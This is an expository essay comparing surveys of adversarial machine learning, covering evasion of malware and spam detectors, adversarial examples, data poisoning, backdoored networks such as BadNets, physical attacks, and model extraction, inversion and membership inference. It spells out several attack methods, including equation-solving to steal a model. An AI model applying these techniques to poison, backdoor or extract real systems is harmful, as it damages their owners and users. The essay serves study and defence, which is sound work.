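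In another scenario, the attacker did not know the trained classifier. He took 100 files, had the target classifier label them, and trained a substitute of the same type. Files he altered to fool the substitute fooled the target almost as often as files altered with full knowledge of the target, at least when the attack did not use mimicry.

In *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, Biggio and his co-authors count this as the first demonstration that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable, contrary to the earlier report. The experiment did refute the idea that a nonlinear boundary is enough protection, but it did not retest the same detector, because the keyword counts came from a different one. The RBF classifier was also somewhat harder to evade than the linear one.

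Šrndić and Laskov then attacked PDFrate, a detector already in real use. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) reports that even simple attacks substantially reduced PDFrate's accuracy. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), Xu, Qi and Evans used no gradients. They changed malicious files at random and searched for variants that kept their harmful behaviour but that the classifier labelled harmless. They found such variants for all 500 malicious files they started from, against both PDFrate and a detector called Hidost. The Hidost result was the nearest thing to a retest of Šrndić and Laskov's own 2013 detector, which had missed one attack in 4,000, because Hidost generalizes that detector's features, as Šrndić explains in his thesis.

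### A timeline with two tracks

Biggio and Roli use a timeline to argue that research on deep networks rediscovered earlier work. One track shows the older field and the other shows the security of deep networks, with dashed lines connecting related findings. They credit the 2013 paper with gradient-based perturbations, iterative attacks, substitute models, and a preference for making the model confidently wrong rather than barely wrong. They see all of these again in later work on deep networks.

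The match is closest for iterative attacks. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues fooled image classifiers by repeatedly taking small gradient steps and clipping the result to keep it near the original image, which is essentially what Biggio and colleagues did in 2013. Neither group invented the procedure. Akhtar and Mian report that Madry and colleagues recognized Kurakin's method as projected gradient descent, a standard optimization technique. Biggio and colleagues say that Golland's 2002 work on "discriminative directions" inspired their version.

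Substitute models are a looser match. Biggio and Roli give the example of defensive distillation, a defence that smooths a network's output so that an attacker finds almost no gradient near the training examples. Papernot and others got around it by attacking a substitute whose gradients were still usable. Biggio and Roli could have pressed the parallel with their own 2013 attack on neural networks harder, since flat scores had already stalled it. The basic idea was old, but the later attackers knew less about their target and generated synthetic inputs instead of collecting real ones. Papernot and colleagues report that a network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the resulting adversarial images.

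The timeline also depends on which dates are used. It goes by publication in conferences and journals, which puts Szegedy and colleagues in the year after Biggio and colleagues. But Szegedy and colleagues had posted their preprint in December 2013, so the real gap was only months, and Biggio and Roli describe the two results as a parallel discovery. They thank Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, for feedback on the timeline. Someone from the other track therefore had a chance to object, though the acknowledgement doesn't show that he endorsed it.

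Biggio and Roli make at least one mistake in their own favour. They describe the 2013 paper's altered images of handwritten digits as the first adversarial examples on that data against nonlinear algorithms. But the demonstration, which turned a "3" into a "7", used a linear SVM. The paper's evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes entirely from PDF files.

### How the other surveys tell it

Akhtar and Mian begin with Szegedy and colleagues, who, they write, "first discovered" the weakness. The claim covers only deep networks that classify images, so Biggio and Roli would have little reason to dispute it. But a reader who starts with Szegedy and colleagues would not learn that spammers were the original attackers.

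Yuan and colleagues give two accounts of where adversarial examples began. Their introduction credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first small perturbations that fooled deep networks. In a later subsection on older work, they credit Dalvi and colleagues with first discussing adversarial examples and Biggio and colleagues with first trying a gradient-based attack. They also say that the discussion goes back "decades", although the literature was thirteen years old at the time.

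In the 2016 preprint of the SoK, Papernot and colleagues write that Szegedy and colleagues "coined" the term "adversarial example", and they describe the 2013 gradient attack as concurrent work. They build on the Berkeley taxonomy and discuss Lowd and Meek, but they do not cite Dalvi and colleagues.

The surveys disagree most visibly about who first observed transferability. Papernot and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues credit Papernot and others, and Biggio and Roli credit their own 2013 experiment. Part of the disagreement is about how different the substitute and target models must be. In the 2013 experiment, they were the same type of classifier trained on different data, as Biggio and Roli acknowledge. Szegedy and colleagues showed that altered images could also fool networks of a different design, and Papernot and others later extended the result to other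 learning methods.

Serban, Poll and Visser agree with Biggio and Roli about the history. They complain that recent publications on deep networks leave out the earlier work and so lose important perspectives. They consider the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues already broad enough to include adversarial examples, which they call one particular technique within the field.

### Whether it is the same attack

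The mathematics supports Biggio and Roli's view that adversarial examples were not a new kind of attack. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the lowest classifier score. With two classes, these are nearly the same problem. Let $d^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gets an input past the classifier. If Biggio and colleagues' attack always found the best solution, it would fail for every limit $d_{\max}$ below $d^*$ and succeed for every limit above it, so an attacker could find $d^*$ by gradually raising the limit. The problem that Lowd and Meek posed in 2005 is even closer to that of Szegedy and colleagues, because the attacker also minimizes the change. Adversarial examples also transfer between models, as the PDF attacks did, which suggests that both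 are instances of the same phenomenon.

Biggio and Roli say that the two groups started from different questions. Their own group wanted to know how a criminal might evade a detector, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and were surprised that changing a network's answer did not require obvious changes to the object or its background. The different starting questions explain why the two papers read so differently, but they are a weak reason to call the attacks different, since the same altered image would fool the network whatever its maker's motive.

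A stronger objection is that the changes to images were almost invisible. Serban, Poll and Visser treat "evasion attack" and "adversarial example" as equivalent terms, but they also say that small perturbations distinguish the newer work. They suggest that early attacks could change every character in a spam email, which is hard to reconcile with the work of Dalvi, Lowd and Meek, who tried to keep changes few or easy to make. Serban, Poll and Visser also argue that the size of a change makes no difference to security because a machine cannot distinguish small changes from large ones. This is true only if no person looks at the input before the system acts on it.

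Even invisible changes were not entirely new. Papernot and colleagues point out that Šrndić and Laskov's 2014 attack inserted content that PDF viewers ignore, so a person opening the file would not see it. But in an adversarial image, every altered pixel is displayed, and people still see the same picture. Yuan and colleagues remark that a person could easily tell the altered digits of 2013 from the originals.

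Yuan and colleagues add that attacks on older systems required knowing how the designers had extracted the features, whereas deep networks usually take raw data. When the features are keyword counts, an attacker who has computed better counts must still build a working PDF file that has them, and Biggio and colleagues warned that some kinds of features are hard to turn back into real objects. With images, the altered pixel values already are the image. The digit classifier of 2013 also worked directly on pixels, so deep networks were not the first systems to have this weakness.

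Deep networks did add features that they learn for themselves. Biggio and Roli describe a test on the vision system of the iCub robot, in which a classifier rejected any image whose learned features were far from those of the training images. This caught attacks that changed an image slightly, but larger changes made the features indistinguishable from those of the wrong object, even though the image still looked nothing like that object. Biggio and Roli conclude that retraining the final classifier cannot fix this, because the problem is in the deeper layers that produce the features. Akhtar and Mian recall that computer-vision researchers were beginning to believe at the time that distances between such features roughly matched how different two images look to a person. The altered images contradicted that belief. The early attacks on spam filters could not have done so, because those filters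 used features that people had chosen.

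## Where and when the attack takes place

An attack is causative on the older taxonomy's influence axis if it changes what a system learns, and exploratory if it does not. The surveys of 2016–2018 mostly kept this division but renamed its two halves, and the new names differed among surveys. Papernot and colleagues also divided attacks more finely, by where in a working system the attacker interferes.

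### From the traffic sign to the brakes

Papernot and colleagues follow data through a system in use, from a physical object or event to the action the system takes. They apply this pipeline to the car that reads traffic signs and to a monitor that looks for attacks on a computer network.

| Step | Car | Network monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Object or event | Traffic sign | Hostile network traffic |
| Sensor | Camera | Packet sniffer on a network card |
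| Digital data | JPEG image | Log of the recorded packets |
| Features | Array of pixel values between 0 and 1 | Packet headers and facts about each connection |
| Model output | Probability of each kind of sign | Probability of an attack |
| Action | The car brakes | The system shuts down infrastructure or blocks the sender |

These steps form the attack surface, the computer-security term for all the points where an attacker can get at a system. An attacker could deface the sign, swap the image file after the camera produces it, corrupt the model, or tamper with the output before it reaches the brakes. These attacks require very different levels of access. Anyone can put a sticker on the sign, but swapping the file requires breaking into the car's software.

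In 2006, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley wrote that they would not discuss how a system translates network events into a form the learner can use. They assumed an attacker who simply supplied data points.

The pipeline describes a model in use after training. Training adds more points of attack, because someone has to collect and check the examples. Training and use overlap in an online learner, which keeps updating as data arrive, so an input to the running system can later become a training example. Papernot and colleagues warn that an attacker can use this to shift a model slowly, and report that such attacks have occurred in spam filtering and network intrusion.

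Huang and colleagues tested attacks of different speeds on a detector of unusual network traffic that retrained every week. The attacker increased his misleading traffic by a constant factor each week, a tactic they call "boiling frog" poisoning. With weekly growth of 5% or 15%, the detector missed many more of his later attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice. Training and use are not separate periods for a system like this, because it learns from the same traffic it has judged.

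### Four powers over training

Papernot and colleagues rank what an attacker can do at training time, from the weakest power to the strongest:

- Reading: he sees some or all of the training data, or a summary of them. He can then train a substitute model and try out inputs on it before sending any to the real system.
- Injection: he adds examples of his own, perhaps as an ordinary user whose data the system collects.
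- Modification: he changes examples that are already there, by attacking the data directly or through an untrusted component that gathers them.
- Logic corruption: he tampers with the learning algorithm itself.

This ladder extends beyond the old causative category at both ends. Barreno and colleagues defined causative attacks by control over training data, which covers injection and modification. At one end of the ladder, an attacker only reads the data and so doesn't influence training. He will normally use what he learns against the finished model, which makes him a well-informed exploratory attacker on the older axis. An attacker at the other end corrupts the algorithm, which influences training but doesn't require touching the data. The ladder therefore ranks attackers by their access during training, whether or not they change the resulting model.

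The ladder also offers defenders the least help against logic corruption. Papernot and colleagues say that such attackers are very powerful and difficult to defend against, and their chapter on poisoning contains no example of one. The chapter divides attacks on the data by whether the attacker can change only the labels or the inputs as well. An attacker who can change only labels has limited options. In one experiment they cite, the attacker had to flip about 40% of the labels at random to degrade a support vector machine. In the 2016 preprint, they add that about 30% was enough when the attacker chose examples the model classified confidently. Both experiments concern two-class problems, where a flipped label is always the opposite of the true one, and Papernot and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to more classes.

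An attacker who controls the inputs can poison a system directly, by supplying the features it learns from, or indirectly, by changing the raw data before the system processes them. An example of indirect poisoning is the attack by Perdisci and colleagues on Polygraph, a tool that learned to recognize computer worms from their network traffic. Polygraph split the traffic into short strings, called tokens, and looked for tokens typical of a worm. The attackers sent worm traffic padded with irrelevant material, and Polygraph built its signatures from the padding. They altered only the traffic, and Polygraph's preprocessing carried the change into the training data. The distinction between raw data and features therefore matters during training too, although the survey's pipeline covers only trained models.

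Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, adopted this ladder and specified what the attacker lacks on each rung. In their version, an attacker who injects data has no access to the existing training data or the learning algorithm, while one who modifies data has full access to the data but none to the algorithm. This makes the rungs easier to tell apart, but if "access" includes knowledge, an important kind of attack no longer fits on the ladder. The most carefully computed poisoning attacks insert new examples, and Papernot and colleagues point out that these attacks assume knowledge of both the algorithm and the training set.

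### How much corruption a learner can survive

The SoK takes its limit on poisoning from Kearns and Li, $\beta \le \epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, where $\beta$ is the corrupted fraction and $\epsilon$ is the target error. The limit applies to both injection and modification. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is about 0.091, which Papernot and colleagues round to 10%.

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, assumes a worst-case adversary. Each time the learner requests an example, the adversary supplies it with probability $\beta$ and may supply anything. He knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state, and he has unlimited computing power. The result also covers an adversary who may alter a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the sample as he likes. Kearns and Li also meant the model to cover accidental errors from careless teachers and faulty transmission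 equipment.

A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that only two rules are possible, and that they disagree about a single input, which makes up 10% of honest data. Among 100 honest examples, about 10 show this input with its true label. The adversary adds 10 more with the opposite label. The evidence for the two rules is now equal, and a learner that settles on the wrong one will have an error rate of 10%. The adversary has contributed 10 examples out of 110, or one in eleven. In general, the evidence balances when

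$$\beta = (1-\beta)\,\epsilon$$

and solving for $\beta$ gives the limit.

Collecting more data does not help, because the adversary's contribution grows in proportion. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* describes it as well known that learning fails at or above the limit, whatever the sample size. Barreno and colleagues also report that the attacker can win when $\beta$ equals the limit, so the "at most" in the SoK should strictly be "less than". Just below the limit, learning is possible but expensive. If $\beta$ falls short of it by $\Delta$, the learner needs at least on the order of

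$$\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the available rules are. Halving the gap quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

A system can still be unsafe when the corrupted fraction is below the limit. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes roughly halved the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognized, with attack messages making up only 1% of the training data, about a ninth of the limit for 90% accuracy. The random label flips had to reach 40% to do their damage, because random errors are much less harmful than those chosen by the adversary in the theorem. A designer can use the bound to decide when to give up on a target accuracy, but it gives little indication of how a given algorithm will behave under a given attack.

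### What became of "exploratory"

In the Berkeley papers, "exploratory" covered every attack that left training alone, whether the attacker wanted to get past a filter or learn about it. Papernot and colleagues use the word just as broadly in their threat model. In their introduction, however, exploratory attacks are those that induce outputs of the attacker's choosing, and attacks that extract a model are called "oracle" attacks. In computer science, an oracle is something that answers queries without revealing how it works. In the threat model, an oracle attack is one way to attack a model without inside knowledge, by sending it crafted inputs and studying its outputs. The introduction therefore separates oracle attacks from exploratory ones, while the threat model counts them as a type of exploratory attack. This inconsistency appears in the 2016 preprint and remains in the 2018 version.

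Chakraborty and colleagues narrowed the term "exploratory" in the other direction. They list evasion, poisoning and exploratory attacks as separate categories, and define an exploratory attacker as someone who queries a model to learn as much as possible about its algorithm and training data. This is close to the 2006 definition, which referred to discovering information, but it leaves out the evasion attacks that the Berkeley group had always included.

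They did not keep to the definition. Their chapter on exploratory attacks begins with attempts to gain information, but the next sentence is about adversarial examples that a model accepts as legitimate, which is evasion. The definition also limits the attacker to black-box access, yet in the chapter's opening example, an attacker with full access to a model that recommends drug doses uses it to infer a patient's genetic marker.

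| Work | Changing what the model learns | Making a trained model err | Learning about a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Causative | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Papernot and colleagues, introduction | Attack on training | Exploratory | Oracle |
| Papernot and colleagues, threat model | Attack on training, poisoning | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Biggio and Roli | Causative, poisoning | Exploratory, evasion | Exploratory by definition, but not evasion |
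| Chakraborty and colleagues | Poisoning | Evasion | Exploratory |

The three-part list of Chakraborty and colleagues is practical because it gives attacks on the confidentiality of models and data their own category, and by 2018 there were enough of these attacks to justify one. But the list combines two of the older axes, the timing of an attack and the attacker's goal. It separates poisoning from the other categories by timing, then separates evasion from exploratory attacks, which happen at the same stage, by goal. It therefore has no category for an attacker who steals information during training.

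In collaborative learning, several parties train one model together. Hitaj and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker could exploit the model while it was still being trained, by training a second network to generate data like the other parties' private data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this attack as a threat to privacy, but their survey's summary table lists it under evasion, although it involves no evasion. Biggio and Roli leave the cell for training-time attacks on privacy empty in their summary table. The attack also counts against the view of Papernot and colleagues that theft during training depends only on access to computers, since here the shared learning itself exposes the data.

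The new surveys adopted "poisoning" more easily, though with some confusion about its origin. Chakraborty and colleagues credit the term to the 2006 paper by Barreno and others, but that paper's definitions use "causative". The sentence giving this credit closely follows one in the SoK, which cites the 2006 paper for the type of attack without crediting anyone with the name.

### Surveys that look only at test time

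Yuan and colleagues say they will discuss the older axes for deep learning. Their taxonomy includes specificity and replaces security violation with false positives and false negatives, but it omits influence because they consider no attacks on training. Their "attack frequency" category refers to whether the attacker computes an altered input in one step or many, not to when the attack takes place. Akhtar and Mian's survey also leaves out poisoning, so the influence axis is no more useful there.

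Yuan and colleagues explicitly restrict their survey to test-time attacks, reasoning that an attacker who is only a customer of an online machine-learning service can send inputs but cannot change the model. This is reasonable unless the service learns from what its customers send, in which case the same attacker can also inject training data.

### Whether a poisoner also controls the test data

Biggio and Roli keep "causative" and "exploratory" alongside the more common names, but their definition of "causative" requires that the attacker can manipulate test data as well as training data. The exploratory attacker can manipulate only test data. This resembles the game in the 2010 Berkeley paper, where the causative attacker chooses a procedure for each kind of data.

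Huang and colleagues had already noticed that some causative attackers control only the training data. In their SpamBayes example, the attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail, which other people write and he cannot alter. Read literally, the definition in *Wild Patterns* makes this dictionary attack neither causative nor exploratory. Kearns and Li's adversary would also fit neither category, because they measure the learner's error on uncorrupted data.

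The formula that Biggio and Roli give for the standard poisoning attack doesn't meet their condition either:

$$\max_{D_c}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_c,\, w)$$

The attacker adds poisoned examples $D_c$ to the clean training data $D_{\text{tr}}$, and the learner finds the parameters $w^*$ that minimize its training objective $\mathcal{L}$ on the combined data. The attacker aims to maximize the resulting model's loss $L$ on a separate set $D_{\text{val}}$, which the attacker leaves untouched. The extra condition is probably loose wording, since the summary table sorts attacks only by whether the attacker changes test data or training data.

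The formula also shows why the old axis was worth keeping, because poisoning and evasion are different computational problems and poisoning requires much more computation. In an evasion attack, the model stays fixed and the attacker searches for the best altered input. In a poisoning attack, every change to $D_c$ produces a different model, so each step of the search requires a full training run. For simpler models, the attacker can replace the inner problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy. Biggio and Roli report that this is impractical for deep networks, and that their group instead developed a method that traces the training procedure backwards.

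### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker builds into a model and later triggers with a particular kind of input. Biggio and Roli illustrate it with an example from BadNets, a 2017 paper on such attacks, in which a corrupted network mistakes a stop sign carrying the attacker's mark for a speed-limit sign. They explain that an attacker might corrupt an already trained network and publish it, wait for a company to adapt it for a product, and then present the trigger to that product.

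A backdoor attack needs both a corrupted network and a marked sign. A clean network has not learned to respond to the mark, and a corrupted network can treat unmarked signs normally, so a test on ordinary signs may reveal nothing. Biggio and Roli classify backdoors as poisoning attacks on integrity. Their requirement that a causative attacker control both training and test data fits a backdoor exactly but fits the dictionary attack badly. An axis with only two values cannot separate the two attacks, even though the dictionary attack starts to block mail as soon as the filter retrains and a backdoor does no harm until someone uses it.

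Barreno and colleagues had already described two-step attacks in the 2010 Berkeley paper, however. In their spam example, the spammer first trained the filter to treat the words of his watch advertisement as harmless and then sent the advertisement. The "red herring" attack on Polygraph is an even closer precedent. The attacker put a meaningless feature into all the malicious traffic that Polygraph trained on, so Polygraph learned to flag only traffic with that feature. He then left the feature out, and his traffic went through. The trigger was the absence of the feature instead of its presence. The Berkeley game can represent both attacks because it has one move for the training data and another for later data. The labels "causative" and "exploratory" record only whether the attacker makes the training move.

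Published networks cause a different problem, because their training may happen in more than one stage. A company that adapts a corrupted network usually trains it further on its own data, which may be clean, so for the company the attack took place before training began. Biggio and Roli also count manipulating an already trained model as poisoning. The Berkeley definition does not cover this case because it refers to training data, but the attack surface in the SoK does, since it lists corrupting the model as a point of attack.

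An attack can have a delayed effect without being a backdoor. Papernot and colleagues report an experiment on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which choose a series of actions to earn rewards. The attacker disturbed the surroundings of a fully trained agent, which acted correctly for several more steps before making the wrong moves. The survey calls such agents "sleeper agents", but the attacker did not interfere with their training, so the attack is exploratory by the older definition.

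### Printed images and patterned glasses

Suppose one attacker changes the pixel values in an image file, while another prints the altered image and holds it in front of a camera. Neither influences training, so both attacks fall into the same class on the influence axis. They are three steps apart in the pipeline, because the first attacker supplies the features directly and the second has to start with a physical object.

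The person with the printout has a harder task, since the camera and the preprocessing might remove the change before it reaches the model. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues altered images with a standard attack, printed them and photographed the printouts. An object-recognition model still misclassified the photographs, and the effect also survived blurring and changes of contrast. Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on the frames of a pair of glasses. They added penalties to the attacker's optimization problem so that it would produce only printable patterns. A face-recognition model then failed to recognize the person wearing the glasses. The attackers could also make the model identify the wearer as a particular other person, though less reliably.

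Papernot and colleagues conclude that physical attacks need specially adapted and often larger changes. They also suggest that attackers may be able to exploit fewer errors when their changes must survive real-world conditions. Someone who tests a car's vision system only with altered files may therefore overestimate what an attacker at the roadside can do. The influence axis does not capture this difference. Akhtar and Mian similarly separate laboratory attacks from real-world ones, but without the intermediate steps.

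The same distinction appears in the survey's overview table of attacks on trained models, where some attackers have full access to the model's inputs and others can reach it "through pipeline only". The second group includes the printouts and the glasses, but also an attack on a malware detector that involves no camera or printer. None of these attackers can write the features themselves. A malware writer has to change the program and let the detector extract its features, just as a spammer has to write an email and let the filter look for words. In the 2014 experiment with 10,000 emails, Biggio and colleagues altered the filter's lists of ones and zeros, which an ordinary spammer cannot access.

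## What the attacker wants

A spammer who wants to evade a filter and a merchant who wants the filter to block a competitor's mail may have the same access to it. The older taxonomy distinguishes them by their aims, using two axes. Security violation is the property that an attack breaks, and specificity is whether the attacker cares about particular inputs or victims. The surveys of 2016–2018 kept both axes in some form, but several changed what the axes measure.

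### Four properties in two pairs

Computer security traditionally sorts harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Papernot and colleagues add privacy to these three. They define an integrity attack as one that induces outputs or behaviour the attacker chooses, and an availability attack as one that keeps legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs or using the system. They group these two because both concern the model's outputs, and attackers often use the same methods for either. They also group confidentiality with privacy, because both concern what the model and its data reveal.

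They also remark that availability is hard to define for a model on its own, because a model that is usually wrong still answers every query. Whether anyone has lost a service depends on the system around the model. In their example, an attacker shows a self-driving car images that make it stop. In the 2016 preprint, the harm is that the stopped car holds up all the traffic on the highway. The 2018 version leaves out the wider environment, and the harm is that the owner cannot use the car.

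The same poisoning attack can count as an integrity violation in one survey and an availability violation in another. In the SoK, Papernot and colleagues discuss all poisoning of training data under integrity, including an attack on support vector machines that adds examples chosen to raise the error on test data. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli count attacks that maximize test error as availability attacks. They define the violations by their consequences. An integrity attack evades detection without disturbing normal operation, while an availability attack disturbs the service for its legitimate users.

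For a defender, the definition by consequences is probably more useful, because it helps predict who will notice an attack. Users complain when a filter blocks their mail, but one spam message that slips through may attract no attention. Biggio and Roli mention an accusation, which Kaspersky Lab denied, that the antivirus company had fed misleading examples to VirusTotal, a shared virus-checking service, so that competitors' products would flag harmless files. Customers of those products would have noticed quickly. The difference is one of degree, though, and neither survey specifies how many errors turn an integrity attack into an availability attack.

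The trust model of 2018 changed how confidentiality is distinguished from privacy. In 2016 the distinction depended on what was exposed, a valuable model or sensitive training data, but now it depends on who distrusts whom. Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a company that runs a diagnostic model. The hospital has a confidentiality problem if it fears that the company will read the records, and a privacy problem if it fears that another customer will reconstruct them by querying the model. The same records are at risk in both cases, but the defences differ, since hiding the records from the company would not stop the model's answers from revealing them to another customer.

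The overview table of attacks on trained models has columns only for integrity and privacy. Model theft, the paper's main example of a breach of confidentiality, appears under privacy, and availability has no column.

### False positives and false negatives

Yuan and colleagues read the older axis, security violation, differently. In summarizing the Berkeley papers, they treat it as the distinction between adversarial examples that are false positives and those that are false negatives, which their own taxonomy calls "adversarial falsification". In malware detection, a false-positive attack makes a harmless program look malicious, and a false-negative attack gets malware past the detector.

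The reading has a basis in the 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues, which links integrity to false negatives and availability to false positives. But that paper starts from two goals of the defender, which are to keep attackers away from the system's assets (integrity) and to keep them from interfering with normal operation (availability). False negatives clearly threaten the first goal, and false positives "tend to" violate the second. Barreno and colleagues treated these errors as the usual means of harming the defender, while Yuan and colleagues kept the errors but omitted the harm.

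Defining attacks by the errors they cause leaves out attacks that succeed without causing any. An attacker who extracts training data or slows a system down may leave all its classifications correct. An attack on a model's outputs can also succeed without changing a label. Papernot and colleagues describe an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, so an attacker only has to lower the confidence. Chakraborty and colleagues list "confidence reduction" as the mildest of their four attacker goals. In their example, the model still recognizes a stop sign, but with a lower probability.

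Defining attacks by false positives and false negatives also excludes systems that do not sort inputs into classes. Biggio and Roli cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because users had taught it to make racist and offensive comments. Tay's replies were neither false positives nor false negatives, but by the SoK's definitions the users attacked its integrity, and the shutdown then ended its availability for everyone.

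The reading also depends on which class the designer calls positive. Barreno and colleagues call malicious inputs positive, so an intruder who gets in is a false negative. In a face-recognition login, "positive" usually means a match, so the same intruder is a false positive. Papernot and colleagues give false positives in face recognition as an example of an attack on integrity, but applying the 2010 correspondence mechanically would put them under availability. Renaming the classes would then change the security violation even though the intrusion was the same.

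With more than two classes, errors cannot be divided into false positives and false negatives, because every misclassification is a false negative for the true class and also a false positive for the predicted one. Yuan and colleagues illustrate one attack with a picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. This error is a false negative for "panda" and a false positive for "gibbon".

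Yuan and colleagues sort adversarial images by what a person sees in them. They call an attack a false negative if a person can recognize the image but the network cannot, and a false positive if a person sees nothing recognizable but the network confidently names an object. This method is workable, but it does not distinguish images by the damage they do.

The choice is partly defensible because the survey covers only attacks on integrity, and false positives and false negatives at least provide a way to sort them. But the survey counts an increase in either error as damage to integrity, so the new axis subdivides integrity rather than restating security violation. The axis also divides the works very little, because the survey's table lists seventeen under false negatives and one under false positives.

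### A test on unrecognizable images

The only false-positive entry is an attack by Nguyen and colleagues, who produced images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people but that a deep network assigns to a class with more than 99% confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which imitates natural selection. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the algorithm keeps a collection of images, including the best one so far for each class. In each round it picks an image, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the new image gets a higher confidence score for a class than the current best image for that class, it replaces that image.

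Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct version, the algorithm changes pixel values. In the indirect version, it changes a small network that draws the image, and the results tend to have regular patterns. Some of the patterned images got into an art contest that accepted only 35.5% of entries.

"False positive" is a loose term for these images. The network reports an object where a person sees none, but a classifier with a fixed list of classes must choose one of them, so no correct answer is available. In the 2016 preprint, Papernot and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that such classifiers can be confident about noise. They consider the security consequences minor, since people would not put these images in any of the classes either. They add that giving a model an extra class for rubbish does not protect it against adversarial examples.

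The harm a misclassification causes depends on how the system uses the answer. In a program that sorts holiday photographs, filing a meaningless pattern under "starfish" is harmless. If a face-recognition login accepted such a pattern as an employee, an intruder could get in, which would violate integrity. If a car mistook one for a stop sign and halted, its owner would lose the use of it, which would violate availability. All three errors are false positives, so that term does not distinguish them.

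The attack also falls outside the survey's own definition of an adversarial example. Yuan and colleagues define the attacker as starting with an image that the network classifies correctly and looking for a small change that alters the label. They call the small change a fundamental premise. Nguyen and colleagues had no original image to stay close to, so the survey's table gives "none" for both the limit on the change and the way of measuring it. Under the survey's definition, its false-positive category would have been empty.

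### Attacks that extract information

By 2017, researchers had developed several ways of learning secrets from a trained model.

In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a patient's record was included reveals the diagnosis. The attack by Shokri and colleagues exploits the fact that models tend to respond differently, often with more confidence, to records they were trained on. The attacker trains several "shadow models" to imitate the target. Because he chose their training data, he can label each of their outputs "in" or "out" according to whether the model was trained on that record. He trains another classifier to tell the two apart, then applies it to the target's output for the record that interests him. According to Papernot and colleagues,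 an attacker who has no suitable data for the shadow models can make some by starting from a random input and changing it until the target confidently assigns it to a class.

Chakraborty and colleagues define membership inference as finding out whether a record comes from the same distribution as the training data. That is much less sensitive than whether the record was in the training data itself. A new patient at the same hospital comes from the same distribution, but his record was not used to train the model. The survey's description of the method is correct.

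Ateniese and colleagues inferred a property of the whole training set instead. They trained many models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, and trained a "meta-classifier" to tell the two kinds of model apart. They could use this to learn about the accents of the speakers in a speech recognizer's training data. The attack need not expose any individual, so it may be more of a problem for the company that owns the data than for the speakers.

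Model inversion infers an unknown part of a model's input from its output. In the first version, by Fredrikson and colleagues, the attacker knows a patient's drug dose and most of the patient's other details. He tries every possible value of a genetic marker and keeps the one that best fits the dose. Papernot and colleagues point out that the marker and the dose are strongly correlated, so the attacker might have been able to infer the marker from the dose without the model.

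A later version of the attack recovered a recognizable face from a face-recognition model, given only the person's name. The method produces a kind of average of the inputs the model assigns to a class rather than an actual training picture. The average looks convincing for faces because each class was one person. For a class such as "dog", the average would not expose anyone's photograph.

Model extraction copies the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this can be simple algebra when an online service returns probabilities along with its labels. A logistic regression with $d$ features computes the probability

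$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

from an input $x$, a list of $d$ weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Rearranging gives

$$w\cdot x + b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The attacker chooses $x$ and the service returns $p$, so each query gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown numbers. After $d+1$ queries with suitably varied inputs, the attacker can solve for all of them. Extracting a model with 20 features takes 21 queries. Extraction is much harder if the service returns only labels.

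Stealing a model can also be a step towards another goal. An attacker can use the copy as a substitute model for evasion, and Biggio and Roli mention privacy attacks as a way for poorly informed attackers to learn more about their target. The copy may also leak training data, because models memorize some of it. The categories of attacker goals describe the final goal of an attack, and a campaign may pursue several goals along the way.

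| Survey | Security violations in its scheme | Treatment of the three privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Integrity, availability, confidentiality, privacy | Covers all three |
| Biggio and Roli | Integrity, availability, privacy | Names inversion and extraction in its summary grid, without detail |
| Yuan and colleagues | Integrity only, divided by type of error | Leaves them out |
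| Akhtar and Mian | None | Leaves them out |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Integrity of the output only | Covers all three as exploratory attacks |

The scheme of Chakraborty and colleagues is the hardest to justify. They devote a chapter to attackers who extract information, but all four goals in their threat model concern incorrect or less confident outputs, so none of them covers an attacker who steals a model without harming its predictions.

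### The two empty cells

Biggio and Roli summarize the field's attacks in a grid of the attacker's goal against the data he controls.

| Data controlled | Integrity | Availability | Privacy or confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | (empty) | Model extraction and inversion |
| Training data | Poisoning that permits later intrusions, including backdoors | Poisoning that maximizes errors | (empty) |

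The Berkeley group had also struggled with the upper empty cell, availability at test time. In 2006 they filled one part of it with an attacker who finds "a set of points misclassified by the learner", without explaining how this would put the system out of service. The cell is hard to fill because an attacker at test time normally controls only his own inputs. If he makes a filter misjudge his emails, everyone else's emails still arrive. To deny other people a service, he has to use up or spoil something they share with him.

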